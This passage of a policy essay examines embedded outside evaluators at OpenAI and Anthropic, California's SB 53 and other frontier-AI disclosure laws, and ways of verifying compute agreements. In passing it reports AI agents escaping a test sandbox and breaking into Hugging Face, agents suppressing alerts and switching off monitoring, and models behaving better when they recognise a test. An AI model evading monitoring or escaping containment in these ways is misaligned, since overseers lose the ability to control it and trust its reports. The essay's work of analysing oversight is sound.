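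They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, because they feared it would use the firings as an excuse to end or severely restrict its work with METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. The following month it announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, but on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

### From outside testing to embedded evaluators

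Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) agrees with METR that such tests come too late. The tests also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every internal use of a model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

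The older contracts also made it hard to publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from agreements with testers. Under one of them, a tester needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything based on the work. Results from a model were confidential if OpenAI had not released the model by the planned publication date, and could stay confidential indefinitely if it never did. The contract's terms were confidential too, so if OpenAI had blocked a report, the tester could not easily have explained why.

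OpenAI described its review of outside evaluators' reports as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it approved several, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. Before releasing an open-weight model, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make it through further training, and it changed those tests after outside experts reviewed them.

Outside evaluators gained deeper access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of one of its risk reports. Unlike readers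 who have only the public version, METR can judge whether the missing passages matter.

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, as it described in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026. Anthropic compared these staff to the examiners governments station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

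A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has its own subject and level of access.

| Company and evaluator | People and time | Access | Limits on what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff | Like an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
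| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff for four months | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, and Apollo can't freely publish what staff say |
| OpenAI: METR | Two assessments planned | For the first, models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
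| OpenAI: Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | The internals of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

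The companies let these evaluators in voluntarily, so either company could decline to renew an arrangement. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will end after a fixed period unless OpenAI agrees to extend them.

The Transluce row has the restriction that matters most in a race between secretive companies. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. If evaluators had worked under these terms in June 2026 and found that Internal Model 1 was dangerous, they could have told OpenAI but not the public, even after the model broke into Hugging Face.

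Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management. Transluce can also complain to the committee about access or redactions. So the committee would know about a dangerous hidden model and could put pressure on the company, while customers and rivals knew nothing about it.

In September OpenAI published principles that give it time to fix a problem before an assessor makes it public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit before it is fixed, but it makes less sense when an evaluator has found that one of the company's public safety claims is false, because people may be relying on that claim.

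### What evaluators can learn from staff

Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, but that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to them. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

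When an evaluator may interview only some of a company's researchers, who chooses them can matter more than how many are chosen. Suppose five of 100 researchers know about a serious fault, and the evaluator may talk to 20. If the evaluator chose the 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five would be 68%. If the company chose them, the chance could be zero even without bad intent, because managers might name the people who usually deal with outsiders, and none of those people might know about the fault.

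An employee who isn't on the list can still come forward, but only with OpenAI's knowledge. That is a lot to ask a few weeks after the company dismissed Korbak, who says his contact with METR was the reason. But a written list does tell people what is allowed, as the dismissed researchers had requested. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

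Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo has access to the system's records, it can check this and report it. Otherwise, it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't tell readers that the monitoring was off.

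This rule is defensible, since employees can be wrong and evaluators shouldn't publish rumours. Apollo also negotiated a useful protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's consent to publish the conditions and limits of the work an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right and will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. This is a clear improvement on the 2025 contract, which required its own terms to be kept secret. A company can still refuse access, but it can no longer hide that it did. Readers could use a long list of refusals to judge how far to trust a favourable report.

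The first complaints have already appeared. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo is supposed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not reward them for subverting their developers' intentions.
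- Strong tests do not make them attempt subversion.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

To test the third claim, Apollo would need a good sample of records from everyday use inside the company. If OpenAI selected the records, Apollo could report only that it found no subversion in them, which is a much weaker conclusion.

### How much assurance this gives

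In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as an outside assessment of a developer's safety and security claims, systems and practices that uses secure access to non-public information. An audit would cover the whole organisation as well as its models, and would continue as the models and risks changed. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing audits of different depth. Auditors see more and have to take less on trust at each higher level. At the lowest, they examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them.

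Transluce's six-week pilot belongs at the lowest level. It concerns OpenAI's alignment tests, and OpenAI decides which models and tests Transluce may see. Apollo's pilot is more ambitious, since it follows models through training, testing and internal use, but it is temporary and depends on OpenAI for access and to confirm what staff say. It is probably nearer to the first level than the second. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but its first assessment would not cover a problem in a different run.

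METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to come closer to the second level. Evaluators with employee-like access can follow up on unexpected findings, and the company can't veto their report. How close it comes depends on how narrow the redactions turn out to be and whether METR can examine every important part of the company's work.

None of the five arrangements comes near the highest level. If only a few teams knew about a company's newest system, as Kokotajlo expects, an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access might work there for months without hearing of it. To rule out a hidden project, evaluators would need access that most employees don't have, such as complete records of how the company uses its computing power.

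### Evaluators as guests

Critics worry that the evaluators depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI chose the four organisations, can reject individual members of Transluce's team, and decides whether Transluce gets more access. Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, which gives it a reason to avoid offending OpenAI. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes some of the pressure, but it still can't study unreleased models without access.

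Goodfire's position is more awkward. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a role that looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell, which counts in favour of its independence. Still, work that mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug training is different from an assessment written for the public, even if it makes the models safer.

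Mowshowitz also gives the best defence of the programme, which is that OpenAI voluntarily let in four credible organisations to study important questions. He nevertheless thinks it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention the stronger promise Altman had made in September. Judging by the published terms, OpenAI has not yet kept that promise, though it still could if the pilots lead to wider access.

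Evaluators that depend on a company have still published unwelcome results. According to NPR, METR published a report in November on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development, and the report led to calls for new regulation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that outside testing also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then widened that monitoring.

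These examples are good evidence that deeper access is worth having even on the company's terms, but weaker evidence about what would happen if an evaluator found something that threatened a company's lead or survival. Throwing evaluators out would have embarrassed OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, but a company that was close to AGI and feared being shut down might accept the embarrassment.

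Publishing a finding may also change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Under the published terms of its pilot, Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and the board's safety committee, but it can't stop a training run.

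METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, which makes them different from the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison. Examiners work for a government, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't send them away. A law like the one Amodei has proposed could require companies to admit evaluators, so that a company could not respond to a bad report by turning away the next evaluator.

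## Laws that require disclosure

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to disclose some of what they know, though it doesn't require any frontier developer to admit outside evaluators. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53 too.

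### Who has to disclose what

The full text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and must produce four kinds of document.

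| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed at least once a year, with major changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | By the day a new model comes out | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
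| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | The same office, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |

The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it.

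The transparency report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. But it is due only when the company deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company that keeps a model for internal use, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, therefore doesn't have to publish one. California partly closes this gap with the confidential summaries.

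The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, so its revenue is probably far below $500 million. If it trained a frontier model, it would have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to publish a framework or send the state any summaries. It also would not need a transparency report as long as it released nothing. The law therefore places the fewest requirements on companies that work only on AGI, the kind GoodAI worried about most.

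Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why. They also have to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk or whether it is following the framework.

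Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company skips the test to release a model on time. The company has broken California law, and it breaks the law again if it then announces that it followed its framework. The state's attorney general can sue, whereas the researchers who scored the White House commitments could only record that they had found no evidence of a test.

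A legal penalty for lying changes the incentives in cheap talk. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a low-ability Sally who wants the demanding job gets 2 if she lies and 1 if she tells the truth. If the expected penalty for lying were more than 1, she would do better to tell the truth, and the employer, Rayco, could start to believe her.

California's penalty is probably too small to do this alone. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 17 hours of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold and about 26 minutes for one with annual revenue of $20 billion. If building the promised safeguards would delay a release by a month and cost $40 million in sales, a company that cared only about money would accept the fine even if it were certain to be caught. But a lawsuit also brings bad publicity and a search through the company's records, which may worry executives more than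 the fine.

The law exempts statements that a company makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misreads its own rules could still be liable for breaking them.

The company also writes those rules. It could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, if it published the revised rules and a justification within 30 days. A company's lawyers now have a reason to prefer vague promises, because precise ones have become easier to enforce.

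### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect, and it depended on vague wording. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

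OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI and Midas disagreed about the wording of OpenAI's framework and about the model. If OpenAI did leave out the safeguards, as Midas believed, both issues determine whether it broke the framework.

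| Reading of the framework | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has it |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk is enough (Midas) | Breach | Breach |
| Both conditions are necessary (OpenAI) | No breach | Breach |

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and thought their wording was clear. The California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists Encode as one of the bill's three sponsors, so the group has an interest in strict enforcement. But Calvin's complaint that OpenAI should have updated its plan before the release is fair, because rules constrain a company much less if it can decide what they meant on the day it releases a model.

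The question about the model is harder for an outsider to answer. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Midas pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. This casts doubt on OpenAI's claim but doesn't disprove it, because a model can do well on those tasks and still fail at much longer ones.

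Midas could not take the case to court, because only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it seems to have published no finding since. The state may have cleared OpenAI or may never have investigated. Midas could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework that the law obliged it to follow. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, said the law set a low bar, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

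### The break-in that California's law missed

A larger weakness of California's SB 53 is that it didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

An event counts as a critical safety incident in four cases:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and this causes death or injury;
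- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The last case excludes evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. KQED says this exclusion covers OpenAI's test, which is debatable because OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not trying to make them deceive it. But nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and it would be hard to show that the models had met every part of the last definition.

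OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). If none of those events injured anyone or met SB 53's deception criterion, the law did not require OpenAI to report any of them to the state. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This comes closer to meeting the deception criterion because it happened outside a test. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

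Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong, though unfinished. By September he was calling its failure to cover the break-in a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, some of which had been less open about their own failures.

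The attorney general, Rob Bonta, meanwhile turned to older laws. He opened an investigation in August, sent OpenAI a subpoena in late September and sued the company on 16 November for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

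No court has yet tested these allegations. The case shows that a company's public assurances can have legal consequences without a special law on AI, although here the state acted only after another company had suffered the harm. It also shows that a state may learn little from subpoenas, since Bonta's office complains that OpenAI responded mostly with public material and redacted messages.

### Protection for whistleblowers

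Staff often reveal hidden failures, so SB 53 also limits what companies can do to silence them. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The same protection applies to reports to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate.

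If the case goes to court, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who used it and inform directors at least every quarter. This meets part of the request in the 2024 "right to warn" letter, but only for some staff. The law defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who builds models and happens to discover a hidden danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal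 acts.

The list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists, the public and outside evaluators. Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, may well have been a covered employee. If so, SB 53 would have protected a report to the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but not the same report to METR.

The European Union goes further in one respect. Its general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it can protect someone who goes public after official channels fail to act or when the danger is imminent. The 2024 letter had asked for similar protection.

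### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

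The EU's AI Act relies more on disclosure to a regulator. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also test and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

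The Act states these duties broadly, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 gives companies a detailed way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. A company that signs the safety chapter sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

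| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main recipient of confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |

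For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine is $300 million, or 300 times California's fine for one violation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model itself and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Under the Code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the European rules better than the Californian ones.

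But the Act mainly covers models that a company places on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research and development before then. OpenAI never planned to release Internal Model 1. California's weaker law therefore has requirements for internal deployment that the European one mostly lacks.

### The blocked Senate bill

On 29 September 2026, the day six AI companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. He used unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. The Senate never voted, so the outcome is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported the bill.

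Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a proposal for an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable technical standards. Developers would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The board could therefore examine models directly, whereas California receives companies' descriptions of them. However, the review is tied to a model's release, so a model kept inside the company would escape it.

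Cruz said he shared the concern about safety but that the bill gave the board and the department too much power. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. He was working on another bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from the Senate negotiations that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

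Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws without a federal replacement have had little success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them by executive order. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. The state can also let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

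Overriding state laws could be a loss, depending on what replaces them. A federal power to test and block dangerous models would be more useful than the reports California requires. A federal law that required only a published plan would mostly reduce companies' paperwork.

### Cost, security and conflicting rules

Companies object to the cost of writing reports for several governments. That cost seems manageable for the companies that SB 53 covers most fully. If compliance took ten people at $300,000 each, it would cost $3 million a year, or 0.6% of revenue for the smallest of them. The legislature also noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Still, $3 million is three times the fine for a single violation, so the cost is a better argument for raising the fine than for weakening the law.

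The case that these laws duplicate work is stronger than the case that they conflict. A company can meet both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one by reporting every incident within 72 hours. But each government defines an incident differently, so lawyers have to check the same event against every definition while engineers are still trying to stop it. Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI urged California to treat companies that met federal or European standards as having met the state's. That would reduce the work, but Californians would lose the reports on internal use if the other standard didn't require them.

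Security is the most serious of the three concerns. A report on how a model escaped could help another model do the same, and an office that holds such reports from every frontier developer is an attractive target for spies. California restricts access to the reports on internal use to officials who need them, and keeps both these and the incident reports out of public records. This protects the information, but voters have to trust the office to act on the reports.

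When Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 is open to the same criticism, because a customer who hears that California regulates frontier AI may assume that the state has tested the models.

### What stays hidden under full compliance

A large developer could train AGI, never release it and still comply fully with SB 53. It would have to publish a framework describing how it would manage a dangerous internal model, but it would not have to disclose that it had one or publish a transparency report. Every three months, or less often if it had chosen another reasonable schedule, it would send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it had made of the risk from internal use.

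The law expressly allows officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it has no similar provision for these summaries. So a few people in Sacramento might know that AGI existed, as a few White House officials do in Kokotajlo's forecast, but the law gives them no power to stop the project.

Developers can also keep smaller failures secret. A developer would not have to report a model that escaped a test, entered another company's systems and did $900 million of damage, as long as nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the developer in the way the law describes. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of reported incidents with the names removed and the figures combined, so readers won't know whether nine incidents happened at one company or several.

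Under SB 53, the state has to trust much of what a company reports. The company assesses its own model and writes the summary, and the law gives the office that receives the summary no right to inspect the model or the computers it runs on.

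## Verifying an agreement between developers who keep secrets

Rival companies and foreign governments see even less of a developer's secret work than California's officials do. If rivals agreed to slow down or meet a common safety standard, they would need their own way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program after joining it.

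### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. A member that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, but the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* calls the lack of any real verification mechanism a major flaw.

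The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the secret Soviet programme, Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of these agents for use on intercontinental missiles. Much of the work took place in laboratories that were supposed to be developing vaccines.

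In 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed tainted meat, which was believable because people sometimes catch anthrax that way. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military site, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect it. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) notes that the leak was confirmed only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments learned the size of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

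In the early 1990s the United States, Britain and Russia visited each other's biological sites. The visits settled little, because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The arrangement had collapsed by the mid-1990s.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, it did so because inspectors might have exposed companies' proprietary information, and because the American ambassador argued that a country could still hide banned work at sites it didn't have to declare. Stricter inspections would have made such work harder to hide but put more proprietary information at risk. The convention still has no inspections. In 2025 President Trump proposed using AI to help verify it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How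 Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members compare information but could not replace a verification system they have never agreed to.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an agreement on AI would need strong verification. They contrast the convention with the treaty on chemical weapons, under which a member can demand an inspection at 12 hours' notice and the accused country can't refuse. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in more than 50 years.

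Large training runs are harder to hide than biological weapons work. A weapons laboratory can look like any other building, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. But insiders may be less likely to expose a secret AGI project, because fewer people would know about it. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat needed a workforce the size of a small city, and it still took 16 years for a defector to expose it. Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people might know about a secret AGI.

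The motives differ too. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before it signed the convention, so it lost little by complying. Both the United States and China want powerful AI, and each would lose a great deal if it stopped while the other cheated.

### What each side would have to see

The evidence that rivals need depends on what they promise. If they promise to slow down, each has to know how many chips the other has, what it uses them for, and whether it has more elsewhere. If they promise to meet a safety standard, each has to know that the model the other tested is the one it uses, and that the other isn't keeping a more dangerous one in reserve.

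The most detailed proposal for slowing down comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. The coalition would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

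The methods they and others propose answer different questions.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power each side has declared | What the chips are doing, and chips sold before the count | Inspectors could start now |
| Watching for data centres | Large undeclared sites | Small or disguised sites | Satellites work now, but checks on power use need the utilities' help |
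| On-site inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | What happens between visits | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Secure hardware | Whether chips ran the work their owner declared | Chips without the hardware, and tampering | Needs years of research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Small, loyal groups | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Review of safety cases | Whether a particular model meets a standard | Models the developer hides, and dangers the tests don't cover | Partly ready |

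### Counting chips

Chips are a good place to start because training takes a predictable amount of arithmetic. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁷ operations, ten times California's threshold for a frontier model. An H100 can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper, but 4 × 10¹⁴ is more realistic for useful work. At that rate, the banned run would take 2.5 trillion chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days. A developer would need about 320,000 chips to finish in 90 days, or about 96,000 to finish in 300.

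Newer chips reduce these numbers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts, including cooling. If a B200 spends the same share of its time on useful work as an H100, the figures are as follows.

| Length of the training run | H100 chips | B200 chips | Power for the B200s |
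|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 320,000 | 143,000 | 320 megawatts |
| 300 days | 96,000 | 43,000 | 96 megawatts |
| 2 years | 40,000 | 18,000 | 40 megawatts |

A cheating developer that is willing to wait therefore needs far fewer chips. Parshall's own estimate for a two-year run is only about 20,000 H100s, because Parshall assumes that each chip does twice as much useful work. Training for much longer than two years would make little sense, since someone who started later with better chips and methods would finish first.

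The number of chips needed to cheat depends even more on the agreement's limit than on the length of the training run. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, which 320 H100s could exceed in 90 days. A limit a thousand times higher would take a thousand times as many chips to break in the same time. This is why the draft also restricts small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A low limit covers more of the dangerous models, especially as better algorithms get more out of each operation, but it also makes cheating much easier to hide.

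New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

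Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. If each were as fast as an H100, they would be enough for three of the 90-day runs at once. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but an inspector couldn't assume so.

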